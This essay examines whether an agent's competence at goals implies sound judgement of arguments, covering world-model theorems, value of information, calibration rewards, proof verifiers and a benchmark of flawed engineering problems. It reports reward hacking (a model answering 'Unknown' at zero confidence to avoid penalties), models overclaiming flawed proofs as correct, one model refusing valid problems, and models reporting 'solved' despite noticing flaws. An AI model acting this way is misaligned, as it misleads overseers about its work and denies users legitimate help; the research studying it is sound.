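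Cifuentes then extends the result to environments that the agent can't fully see. Surprisingly, it holds even for an agent to which every state looks the same, because the goals still refer to the true states. An agent that moves at random will eventually load the machine and pull the lever ten times, so its only real decision is which button to press first. It needs the right probability to make that decision well, but it may never find out whether it has made a clip, so, as Cifuentes notes, it can achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that sees the same thing everywhere could be perfect while knowing nothing about the true states. The result might also be false if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

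Cifuentes shows that a much narrower set of goals is enough for agents that don't randomise. The goal "at most seven good clips in ten" covers 968 different orders of good clips and jams, while each new goal allows just two sequences, such as three good clips in a row or one jam. If the true probability of a good clip is 0.7, the chances of these are 34 and 30 per cent, so the agent should go for the clips. If the choice is four good clips or one jam, the chances are 24 and 30 per cent, so it should go for the jam. Those two choices by a perfect agent are enough to place the probability between 0.68 and 0.72.

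Richens and Everitt (2024) had earlier studied changes in the environment instead of changes in the goal. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, they proved that an agent able to adapt to a large range of such changes must have learned a causal model, which represents which variables affect which. Their proof covers only tasks where the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment, such as classifying images, and it recovers only the variables that influence how well the agent does. In the later paper, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose two gauges always move together and none of the agent's actions moves one without the other. The agent can achieve every goal without knowing which gauge drives the other, but it would need that knowledge to adapt if someone cut the link between them.

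### What the recovered model leaves out

The theorems are relevant to the paperclip maximizer because, although it has a single final goal, it has many instrumental ones. An agent that only ever does one thing might succeed by following a script. But if the maximizer can get steel, repair machines, win over engineers and change course when something goes wrong, it is competent at many goals, and it must have accurate information about whatever those goals depend on. That supports the weakest version of the link. The recovered model contains only the probabilities of what happens after each action, though, so it has no information about whether paperclips are worth making.

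The theorem also doesn't show that the agent can state what it knows. A physicist could work out a good deal of mechanics by filming a cyclist who leans at the right angle in every bend, but the cyclist may be unable to write down a single equation. Like the physicist, the observer at the clip machine worked out the figure 0.7, by designing and comparing a long series of choices. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a model, but have not shown that the agent uses it to plan, and that they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

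An agent may also know more than its behaviour reveals, for example if it has accurate beliefs but plans badly. And an agent can behave consistently but still have false beliefs. If it acts competently by the standards of a false model, the same recipe recovers that false model. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the agent actually succeeds.

An agent needs more than a world model to assess someone else's argument. Suppose an engineer tells the agent, "The lever is red, and red levers work seven times in ten, so this one does too." The conclusion is correct, and an agent that could connect the sentence to its own information might confirm that. But the reasoning is bad, and the agent can't tell this just from knowing how often the lever works. To judge the argument, it would have to represent the premises, ask whether there is any reason to believe them, and see whether the conclusion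 follows.

Many claims also make no difference to any of the agent's tasks. Nayebi observes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between states that its goals never test. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, make a similar point about agents that have to work out from experience which of several environments they are in. A successful agent's memory must distinguish two environments if they call for incompatible actions at the same point, but needn't if the same actions are best in both. To recover how an environment works, Yamin and colleagues have to add "probe" goals that test one-step predictions, and assume that the agent's memory holds enough to value them correctly.

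Questions about the past can fall outside the model. In a Markov environment, the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so an agent could achieve every goal without any opinion about what caused the First World War. Explanations of past events often depend on what would have happened otherwise, and Nayebi shows that even a perfect model of this type does not in general determine that. Suppose two medicines each cure half the people who take them. You can't tell from those figures whether a patient who recovered on one would have recovered on the other.

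Even within one environment, an agent's knowledge can be accurate in some parts and not in others, so it can succeed at some goals and fail at others. Lu and colleagues built an agent for a maze with 625 positions and checked which parts of its implied model were accurate. When they put a key and a door where the model was accurate, the agent found them by nearly the best route, but when they put a pen and paper where it was inaccurate, the agent often went round in circles.

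### Environments that contain arguments

In science and negotiation, an agent has to deal with arguments. In the theorem's terms, we can treat an argument as an action and the response to it as the next state. To achieve many goals in such an environment, an agent would need an accurate model of the responses. In a negotiation, as with the conscientious engineer, this means predicting which arguments will persuade people, including bad arguments.

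Success requires an agent to judge arguments only if their soundness affects what happens, as it does with a proof checker. Suppose the action is submitting a particular proof and the next state is acceptance or rejection. The probability of acceptance is 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and the error bound is zero in both cases. If an observer lets the agent choose between the goals of getting the proof accepted and getting it rejected, any agent with a failure rate below 1 has to choose correctly, because the other goal is impossible.

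If an agent passed this test for every proof the environment allows, its policy would contain a verdict on each one. But this conclusion follows almost entirely from the assumption, because being competent at goals about every proof already means being able to tell valid proofs from invalid ones. The theorem doesn't show that an agent that makes paperclips well would have that ability.

In empirical science, experiments connect only some claims to outcomes. An agent that wants springier wire will need to predict how different alloys behave. But if two theories explain the springiness differently and recommend the same recipe, the agent can make the wire without deciding between them. Whether it would still benefit from finding out which theory is right is a separate question.

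The theorem's other assumptions also fit negotiation badly. The proof lets the agent return to the same state as many times as the goal requires, but a negotiator can't return to the moment before the opening offer, because people remember what they have heard and change how they respond. Their beliefs are also hidden, so at best Cifuentes's extension applies, which uses goals that an agent can achieve without knowing that it has.

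There are also so many possible arguments that most of the ones an agent meets will be new to it. That could be the basis of a more interesting result. If an agent kept succeeding with unfamiliar arguments in an environment that rewarded only sound ones, memorised verdicts couldn't explain its success, and it would need some general method of assessing arguments. None of these theorems shows what that method would be, or whether it would carry over from proofs to history or ethics.

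A system might also learn to judge arguments even if none of its goals required it. Zhu suggests that language models may acquire implicit knowledge of the world by predicting text, because the text describes so many actions and their consequences. The text also contains many arguments and criticisms of arguments, so a system might learn to judge reasoning in the same way. If it then turned out to be good at pursuing goals, neither ability need have produced the other.

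## When a goal gives a reason to seek the truth

The world-model theorems show what a successful agent must already know about its environment, but not whether it has a reason to find out more. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that handles it properly, and often raises it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of this idea in an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 article by Janina Hosiasson.

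### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent can either act now or make an observation first. It gives each possible result *e* of the observation a probability P(e), and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of an act *a* once the agent has learned *e*. Good's result is that

sum over e of P(e) × [highest EU(a | e) of any act] ≥ highest, over all acts, of [sum over e of P(e) × EU(a | e)]

The left side is the value of observing before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The inequality holds because the best act now, *a\**, is still available after any result e, so the best act at that point has an expected utility of at least EU(a\* | e). Multiplying by P(e) and summing over all the results gives a total at least as large as the expected utility of *a\** now. The total is strictly larger if some possible result would make another act better than *a\**.

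Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. If every American state adopts the tax regime that maximises its own residents' income, the country earns at least as much as it would under any single national regime. Similarly, an agent that can choose a different act for each result does at least as well as one that must choose a single act for all of them.

The proof assumes that the observation takes no money or time, causes no missed opportunities, and does not change the events that the payoffs depend on. The agent must also update by conditionalization, which means that after learning *e*, it gives every claim the probability it previously gave that claim on the supposition that *e* was true. It must then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Even under these conditions, a particular observation may mislead the agent, because the theorem is only about what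 the agent should expect beforehand.

### What a judge of arguments is worth

Suppose the paperclip workshop's usual wire yields 50 crates of clips. A new alloy would yield 100 crates if it runs through the machine smoothly and none if it jams. An engineer argues that the alloy will run smoothly, and the agent gives her conclusion a probability of 0.5. Each wire then has an expected yield of 50 crates.

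If the agent could find out for certain whether she is right, it would use the alloy when she is and the usual wire when she isn't:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75 crates

Perfect information is therefore worth 25 crates. Now suppose the agent can consult a judge of arguments who is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the conclusion is true or false. The judge will endorse the argument half the time, and the alloy then has an 80 per cent chance of working. If the judge rejects it, that chance is only 20 per cent, and the agent uses the usual wire:

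0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65 crates

This judge is worth 15 crates, so the agent should be willing to trade up to that many for the verdict. Raising the judge's accuracy to 90 per cent would be worth another 5 crates, so an agent that cared only about clips would not trade 6 for it.

A good judge can also be of no use to the agent. If the usual wire yields 85 crates, an endorsement from the 80 per cent judge raises the alloy's expected yield only to 80, so the agent will use the usual wire whatever the verdict.

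| Judge's accuracy | Value if the usual wire yields 50 crates | Value if it yields 85 crates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 15 | 0 |
| 90% | 20 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 25 | 7.5 |

If the new alloy isn't for sale, the engineer's argument can't affect any available choice, so even a perfect verdict on it is useless. Bostrom writes in a note that information has no value to you if it will never affect any of your decisions, unless you value knowledge for its own sake. A goal therefore gives an agent a reason to judge well only where the judgement could change what it does, and only as long as the benefit of better judgement outweighs the resources it takes.

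That limit applies to the question of whether paperclips are worth making. The same act yields the most paperclips whatever the answer is, so the answer has no value for the maximizer's goal. An answer could be useful to an agent that is unsure what it values, because it could change the agent's choice. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) extends the theory to agents that refine their own values, and finds that they can expect to benefit from doing so, even in games where the players are in extreme conflict.

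### Whether general skill is cheaper

Someone who thinks competence brings good judgement can object that this argument counts the effort of each judgement separately. Learning to reason well in general may take an agent less effort than learning a separate skill for every kind of question. The agent would then also be good at judging arguments that make no difference to its goal, because it had no reason to leave them out.

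Suppose the agent meets 100 kinds of question, of which 40 affect its output. Learning to judge one kind uses 10 crates and, if that kind affects output, brings in 15. Learning the 40 kinds separately gives a net gain of 40 × (15 − 10) = 200 crates. Learning a general skill that covers all 100 kinds uses 250 crates, so the net gain is 40 × 15 − 250 = 350. The agent should learn the general skill, which also lets it judge the other 60 kinds, which might include history and ethics, without using more crates. If only 20 kinds affected output, the separate skills would gain 100 crates and the general one 50. With these numbers, the general skill is better when more than 25 kinds affect output.

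The reply is strongest for the agents that people worry about, since a machine that has to deal with mines, engineers and power grids faces many kinds of question. But the example assumes that a single skill covers them all. If judging alloys and judging moral arguments draw on different abilities, the agent has no reason to develop the second. The reply also addresses only whether the agent would have the ability, not whether it would use it. Even an excellent judge of moral arguments needs time to think one through, and the maximizer's goal gives it no reason to spend that time on whether to make paperclips.

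### When knowing more does not help

Bostrom expects many agents to want better cognition, but he lists exceptions, one of which concerns consistency. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a 60 per cent chance, and no rain also a 60 per cent chance, would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay exactly $1 whether or not it rains. Philosophers use such "Dutch books" to argue that beliefs should obey the rules of probability. Bostrom replies that an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker may lose little by leaving some of its beliefs inconsistent, and may save effort.

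Bostrom's example of an agent that needs less thought is the sea squirt. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. An agent may also have a final goal that involves not knowing something, or may do better in a negotiation if others can see that it doesn't know something. At the other extreme, Bostrom thinks an agent with a fairly unbounded goal and a chance to become the first superintelligence would value cognitive enhancement very highly. The paperclip maximizer may be such an agent, so greatly improving any ability that would help it make clips could still be worth the resources.

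Free information can leave an agent worse off when other people react to its gathering it. Suppose a mine holds either ore worth 100 crates to the agent or nothing, with equal probability. The owner doesn't know which and will sell for 40, so buying without a survey has an expected gain of 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10. If the agent surveys the mine in secret, it buys only when there is ore and expects to gain 0.5 × 60 = 30. But if the owner sees the agent surveying, an offer to buy will reveal that there is ore, and the owner will ask for 100. The agent then gains nothing whether or not there is ore, so the free survey has reduced its expected gain by 10 crates. The theorem doesn't apply because the survey changes the price. Wheeler describes a traditional defence of Good's principle, which holds that apparent exceptions merely hide a cost of learning. The mine fits that description, but an agent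 still has to notice the cost.

Ahmed and Salow give a stranger case, in which the agent's evidence is imprecise. An unmarked clock has one hand, which points in one of 60 directions numbered 0 to 59. If the hand is at 53, a quick look tells you only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. You can bet that the number is odd or that it is even, and either bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Before you look, odd and even are equally likely, so neither bet is worth buying. After you look, two of the three remaining positions are even, so "even" seems to have a 67 per cent chance. You buy that bet and lose, because 53 is odd. If the hand is at an even number, you bet on odd and lose in the same way. You can work all this out beforehand, so you should refuse to look.

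One objection is that you could notice which three positions were still open and infer that the hand was at the middle one. Ahmed and Salow reply that you can have evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is. They concede that this is disputed, but say that Good's theorem can hardly be a platitude if it depends on how that dispute is settled. They replace "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and to look only when looking is a way to do that. The judge of the engineer's argument passes this test because the agent uses the alloy if the judge endorses the argument and the usual wire otherwise.

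### False beliefs that pay

In the cases so far, knowing less has sometimes been harmless or helpful. False beliefs might also help, which is a more serious challenge to the link between success and truth. A comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) mentions the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that perceives a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away and survives more often as a result.

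Much of the benefit in such cases comes from caution, which doesn't require a false belief. Suppose an animal loses 1 unit of energy by escaping needlessly and 100 by failing to escape from a real predator. It should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent. An animal that accurately estimated the chance at 2 per cent for each rustle would therefore run at the right times, and so would one that wrongly believed every rustle was a predator.

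In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett excluded cases that amount to a sensible policy of this kind. They looked for false beliefs that evolution favoured for their own sake, rather than lucky mistakes, breakdowns, or by-products of a system that is useful overall. Of the candidates they surveyed, only "positive illusions" qualified. These are unrealistically favourable beliefs about things such as oneself and one's future.

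Among their critics, Wilson and Lynn (2010) argued that adaptive belief systems rely heavily on false beliefs, but that the case for positive illusions in particular is weak. Scientific American's *You Have Superpowers* reports that psychologists Josh Ackerman, Jenessa Shapiro and Jon Maner instead proposed that a pessimistic belief can be useful. In their account, women tend to underestimate men's interest in commitment, which leads men to put more effort into courtship and so makes relationships more stable.

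In these candidate cases, a false belief helps by influencing a person's effort or other people's behaviour. An artificial agent that could put in the effort, or behave confidently, without holding the belief would get the benefit and keep its accurate information. Whether a particular system could do this depends on how it works, so the human cases show that false beliefs can help people but not that they would help a machine.

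### Whether fitness beats truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his collaborators claim much more broadly that natural selection doesn't in general favour true perceptions. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues compare two strategies. One estimates the true state of the world and acts on the estimate, while the other responds only to expected fitness, the average reproductive payoff, without making such an estimate. They prove that the fitness strategy does consistently better, and that its advantage grows with the number of different perceptions an organism can have.

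Hoffman and Singh (2012) note that fitness depends not only on the world but also on the organism, its current state and the type of action. Suppose an animal needs a moderate amount of salt and has to choose between two patches of ground. Each has a salt level from 1 to 6, all equally likely, and the payoffs for the six levels are 0, 4, 10, 10, 4 and 0. The animal sees each patch as one of two colours. If the colours separate low levels (1 to 3) from high ones (4 to 6), they don't help it choose, because both groups have the same average payoff. If one colour marks levels 3 and 4 and the other marks the rest, the animal can pick a patch with a payoff of 10 whenever there is one.

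| What pays | Colours separate low from high | Colours separate 3 and 4 from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| A moderate amount of salt | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| As much salt as possible (payoff = level) | 4.3 | 3.5 |

The first row illustrates Hoffman's point. In the second row, the animal has run short of salt, and the colours that suited its earlier need are now useless. Perceptions tuned to one payoff can work better than an accurate ranking while that payoff lasts, but an agent whose goals change often would need new perceptions for each goal or some information about the salt itself. The theorem therefore does not contradict the result that competence at many goals requires an accurate world model.

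The theorem also depends on what counts as seeking the truth. In the model used by Prakash and colleagues, the truth strategy settles on the single most probable state of the world. Suppose a berry has a 60 per cent chance of being food, with a payoff of 10, and a 40 per cent chance of being poison, with a payoff of −50. An animal that acts on its best guess eats the berry, for an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14. An animal that responds to expected fitness leaves the berry alone, but so does one that believes the true probabilities and weighs the payoffs. The first animal does worse because it ignores its own uncertainty, and Good's theorem does not support doing that.

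Leaving things out may still save time and energy. Mark et al. (2010) compare perception to the icons on a computer desktop, which let people use the machine by hiding how it works. Such shortcuts can fail badly when conditions change. The science writer Michael Shermer (2015) describes a beetle whose males mistake discarded beer bottles for females, because both are large, brown, shiny and dimpled. The males mount the bottles until they die from heat, starvation or ants. Shermer thinks Hoffman's theory deserves serious testing, but doubts that a more accurate perception of reality could fail to be adaptive. The beetle gives his doubt some support, since a male that could tell bottles from females would have lived longer once there were bottles around.

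### Good reasoning as more than a tool

All these arguments concern what good reasoning is worth to an agent with some goal. In 2003 the philosopher Thomas Kelly attacked the idea that good reasoning is only a matter of serving one's goals. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), a handout for a university course, gives his definitions. Epistemic rationality is the kind you display when you believe what your evidence strongly supports and don't believe what it makes improbable. Instrumental rationality is the kind you display when you take the means to your ends. On the view Kelly attacks, epistemic rationality is just instrumental rationality in the service of goals such as finding out whether something is true.

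Kelly objects that reasons for belief don't depend on a person's goals in the way this view implies. Suppose you would rather not know how a film ends, and someone tells you. You now have a good reason to believe it ends that way, although you had no goal of finding out. Some philosophers reply that the relevant aims belong to our communities, not to us individually. That may explain why people hold one another to standards of evidence, but it is less clear how it would apply to a machine that belonged to no such community.

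If Kelly is right, the paperclip maximizer can reason badly about things that never affect its output. If it saw strong evidence about the causes of the First World War and believed the opposite of what that evidence supports, it would be making a mistake, even if this never reduced its output. Its success at making paperclips would then be poor evidence of how well it judges reasoning in general. But Kelly's objection doesn't rule out a link between competence at pursuing goals and the ability to judge reasoning. It also doesn't give the machine a motive to correct the mistake, because a standard can apply to an agent that has no interest in meeting it.

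### Right-or-wrong grading

Developers face a version of the same problem when they train language models. The reward shapes the model during training, whether or not the model wants it or calculates with it. Training can still encourage good judgement in some matters and not in others, depending on what earns reward.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models state falsehoods with confidence partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates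 in three attempts.

They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and for *t* = 0.75 it is 3.

Take a 100-question exam on which a student is certain of 60 answers and has a one-in-four chance on each of the other 40:

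| Penalty for a mistake | Average score if the student guesses on the 40 | Score if the student writes "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |

With no penalty, the student should answer everything, so being able to tell weak answers from strong ones adds no points. With a penalty of 1 point, that ability adds 20 points compared with answering everything. In Good's terms, the penalty makes the student's best act depend on how likely the answer is to be right.

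The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, rewards accurate probabilities. If a model's probabilities for some group of texts are systematically too high, lowering them improves its score. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. After this stage, its confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its responses, but the model may still have had the underlying information. Kalai and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's internal activity contains information about whether its statements are accurate, so a model can give a confident wrong answer while having some information that the answer is doubtful.

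### Whether better scoring repairs calibration

If the grading is to blame, changing it should help. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained small language models to give an answer together with a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Rewarding only correct answers produced the most overconfident models. One of the better schemes gives a point for a correct answer and then deducts the square of the gap between the confidence and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that has a chance *p* of being right does best by reporting *c* = *p*, and its average reward is then

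p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with *p*, so the scheme rewards both being honest about confidence and finding the right answer. But if the scheme deducts twice the squared gap, the average reward for an honest attempt is p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. On a question with a 30 per cent chance of success, an honest attempt earns −0.12 on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, given with a confidence of zero, earns 0.

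Tan and colleagues found that a model could learn to do this. They trained Qwen 2.5, a model with 3 billion parameters, on reading questions with some of the source texts removed. On the hard questions, it answered 21.0 per cent correctly when they rewarded only correctness, 20.3 per cent with the single deduction and 9.6 per cent with the double one. Some of its responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture. Another scheme, which gave the same model no incentive to answer wrongly, still cut its accuracy on easier mathematics questions from 53 to 33 per cent.

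*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes training models directly on targets of the kind Kalai and colleagues proposed. An earlier attempt by other researchers had failed because the target had no effect on the model's behavior. The paper traces this failure to a standard training method that compares several responses to one question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. Suppose half the responses are wrong and half are "I don't know". With a penalty of 1 point, the rewards are −1 and 0, and the method subtracts their average and divides by their spread to get −1 and +1. With a penalty of 9 points, the rewards are −9 and 0, which also become −1 and +1. The division therefore removes the size of the penalty, which was the model's only signal of how cautious to be.

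They left out the division and scaled the rewards so that very large penalties wouldn't dominate training. As the requested accuracy rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the share of questions that a model with 4 billion parameters declined rose from about 19 to about 49 per cent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, still short of the requested 90. When they required it to answer everything, it did almost as well as a model they had trained only to be correct (57.4 against 58.2 per cent).

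The improvement was much smaller on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge on which the model could answer only about 5 per cent of questions correctly. It declined more questions than the ordinary model did, but the accuracy of the answers it gave was on average 38 percentage points below the requested level, compared with 39 for the ordinary model. He and colleagues suggest that on such tests the model often doesn't know the fact, which leaves less room for separating questions it can answer from those it can't.

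## Solving a problem and judging a solution

A well-calibrated model's confidence roughly matches how often it is right, but the model may still be unable to find the mistake in a particular solution. It is easiest to test whether skill at solving problems brings skill at judging solutions in mathematics and engineering, because people can check whether a solution is correct without relying on the model. If a model can solve problems well but judge solutions badly even in these fields, we have less reason to expect the two skills to occur together in history or ethics.

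### Why judging might be easier, and why it might not

Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes searching, but once someone proposes 83 and 97, a single multiplication confirms them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) relates the idea that checking is easier than finding to two older distinctions. Psychologists distinguish recalling a name from recognising it, and computer scientists ask whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly is also one it can solve quickly (the "P versus NP" question). *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to chains of deductions, where judging whether a given sequence of steps holds together is easier than discovering a whole sequence from the premises to the conclusion.

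Judging a solution can still take a lot of work. One bad step is enough to ruin a proof, so a judge who checks 49 steps correctly but misses an error in the fiftieth may accept an invalid proof. A judge can also be too strict. If it wrongly objects to 1 per cent of valid steps, it will accept a valid 50-step proof only about 61 per cent of the time (0.99^50). Making it more lenient would reduce these wrongful rejections but let more real errors through. A judge also has to follow whatever method the solution uses, whereas a solver can pick one it knows well. *The Future of Facts* mentions research in which models seemed better at generating answers than at verifying them.

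Training can widen the difference between solving a problem and judging a solution. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. If the teacher marks only final answers, the pupil gets full marks and doesn't learn that the method is invalid. Right-or-wrong grading of language models has the same flaw, besides encouraging guessing, because a correct answer earns the full reward whatever steps led to it.

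### Training a model to check proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained with final-answer rewards do extremely well in contests with numerical answers, but often write invalid proofs and accept proofs with obvious logical flaws. The researchers, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, decided to train models directly to check proofs.

They collected 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs, had a language model write the proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. They then trained a model, the "verifier", to read a problem and a proof, list any faults and predict the score. Apart from a condition on format, its reward was

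1 − |predicted score − expert score|

Rewarding a verifier only for its score has the same problem as rewarding a solver only for its final answer. If a proof deserves 0, the verifier gets the full reward for predicting 0, even if the fault it describes does not exist. So Shao and colleagues also had experts score the verifier's critiques, and trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. When they multiplied the verifier's reward by this judgement, the average quality of its critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier itself measured that quality, so the figures may overstate the improvement. The predicted scores were no more or less accurate than before, so testing only the scores would not have revealed the improvement.

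The model that wrote the proofs had a related weakness. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found faults. It could repair those faults once the verifier had pointed them out. They therefore based 76 per cent of its reward on the proof and 24 per cent on its assessment of the proof, which earned credit only for an accurate score backed by a sound critique:

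| The proof | The model's own score for it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | 0, with the real faults listed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0 |

The best strategy under this scheme is to find and fix faults before answering, and to admit any that remain. In the final system, a single model wrote proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised them for up to 16 rounds. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a North American undergraduate contest, it scored 118 out of 120; the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof. One system can evidently learn both to write proofs and to judge them, but this one learned to judge them from experts' verdicts, after rewards for right answers had failed to teach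 it.

In the last two rounds of training, repeated checks by the models replaced the mathematicians' labels. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested how much a model can improve by training only on its own verdicts. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma initially solved 31.0 per cent of the puzzles. It reached at most 44.8 per cent after training on its own verdicts, compared with 53.3 per cent after training on true ones. The 12-billion-parameter version almost closed this gap (52.8 against 53.6 per cent), but the 1-billion-parameter version improved only from 7.8 to 8.4 per cent in the simplest version of the experiment. The larger models' verdicts clearly contained useful information that their first answers did not,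 but the smallest model was perhaps too weak at solving the puzzles to judge solutions usefully.

### How a comparison can mislead

Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, had GPT-4 and GPT-5 solve 800 problems and also judge somebody else's worked solution to each one. Half the problems came from a collection of school word problems called GSM8K and half from a harder one called MATH. To judge a solution, the model had to give the number of the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-5 judged 70.5 per cent of the solutions correctly on MATH problems it had solved, compared with 24.6 per cent on those it had not. The pattern was the same for GPT-4 and for the school problems.

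But a judge with no skill could produce those numbers. On MATH, GPT-5 accepted 87.4 per cent of the error-free solutions but identified the faulty step in only 7.4 per cent of the flawed ones. Its overall score was 38.6 per cent, which implies that about 39 per cent of the solutions were error-free. A judge that always answered "no error" would also have scored about 39 per cent. If easier problems more often came with error-free solutions, the error-free share might be 70 per cent for the problems GPT-5 solved and 26 per cent for the rest. The same judge would then score 70 per cent on the solved problems and 26 per cent on the others, almost exactly as GPT-5 did. Zhang and colleagues warn that the difficulty of a problem may affect both results.

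The marking was also too strict in places. One solution to "compute tan 315°" wrongly states that in the fourth quadrant the sine is positive and the cosine negative. GPT-4 described that mistake but placed it in step 3. The answer key had step 2, so the critique counted as wrong. The key numbers the steps from zero, so GPT-4 may have counted from one. If that happened often, it could explain much of the poor performance on flawed solutions.

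The solving scores also look odd. GPT-5 solved only 30.5 per cent of the MATH problems, while *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) reports that the older GPT-4.1 scored 87.6 per cent on 500 problems from the same collection. The marking may have failed to recognise some of GPT-5's correct answers. The study is therefore weak evidence in either direction. A more informative test would use sound and flawed versions of the same problem, scored separately, with a verified answer key.

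### Problems with an impossible twin

In autumn 2026, Yang and Wang ran a test of this kind using 30 pairs of mechanics problems (*Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved*, 2026). Each pair consists of a valid problem and a copy that they made impossible by changing one number or assumption. In one flawed copy, a beam carries a load that would already have made it collapse, and in another, a disk spins faster than its bursting speed. Two independent numerical methods had to agree on every answer to within one part in a million, and a separate engineering program confirmed the flaws in three of the five types of problem.

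The models answered without tools, and nothing in the prompt warned them that a problem might be flawed. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". A reply counted as rejecting the problem if it gave the status "cannot solve" or withheld a required answer. The models also tackled 25 other valid problems of the same types, which supplied the score for solving. (Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are all Claude models from Anthropic.)

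| Model | Valid problems solved (of 25) | Flawed problems rejected (of 30) | Valid twins wrongly rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 25 | 23 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 | 0 |
| Opus 5.5 | 23 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 23 | 29 | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 23 | 27 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 22 | 30 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 20 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 | 1 |
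| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 22 | 3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 14 |

The rank correlation between solving and rejecting was 0.70, where 1 means that both scores put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Competence at solving was therefore a fair guide to judgement across the whole group, but a poor one for the five models in the middle, which solved between 13 and 19 problems. Their rejections ranged from 3 to 28, and the correlation among them was only 0.1. Opus 4.8 solved three more problems than GPT-5.5 but rejected a quarter as many flawed ones. Fourteen models are a small sample, though, and several are versions of one another. Yang and Wang also picked the types of problem partly because Sonnet 5 struggled with them, which may make that model look worse than it is.

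The last column of the table matters because a model could reject flawed problems by rejecting everything. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems and 14 valid ones, each time citing only the difficulty of calculating by hand. The other 13 models were much better at telling flawed problems from valid ones. They rejected flawed problems 279 times and identified the flaw that Yang and Wang had planted in 275 of those cases.

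### Noticing a flaw and still reporting "solved"

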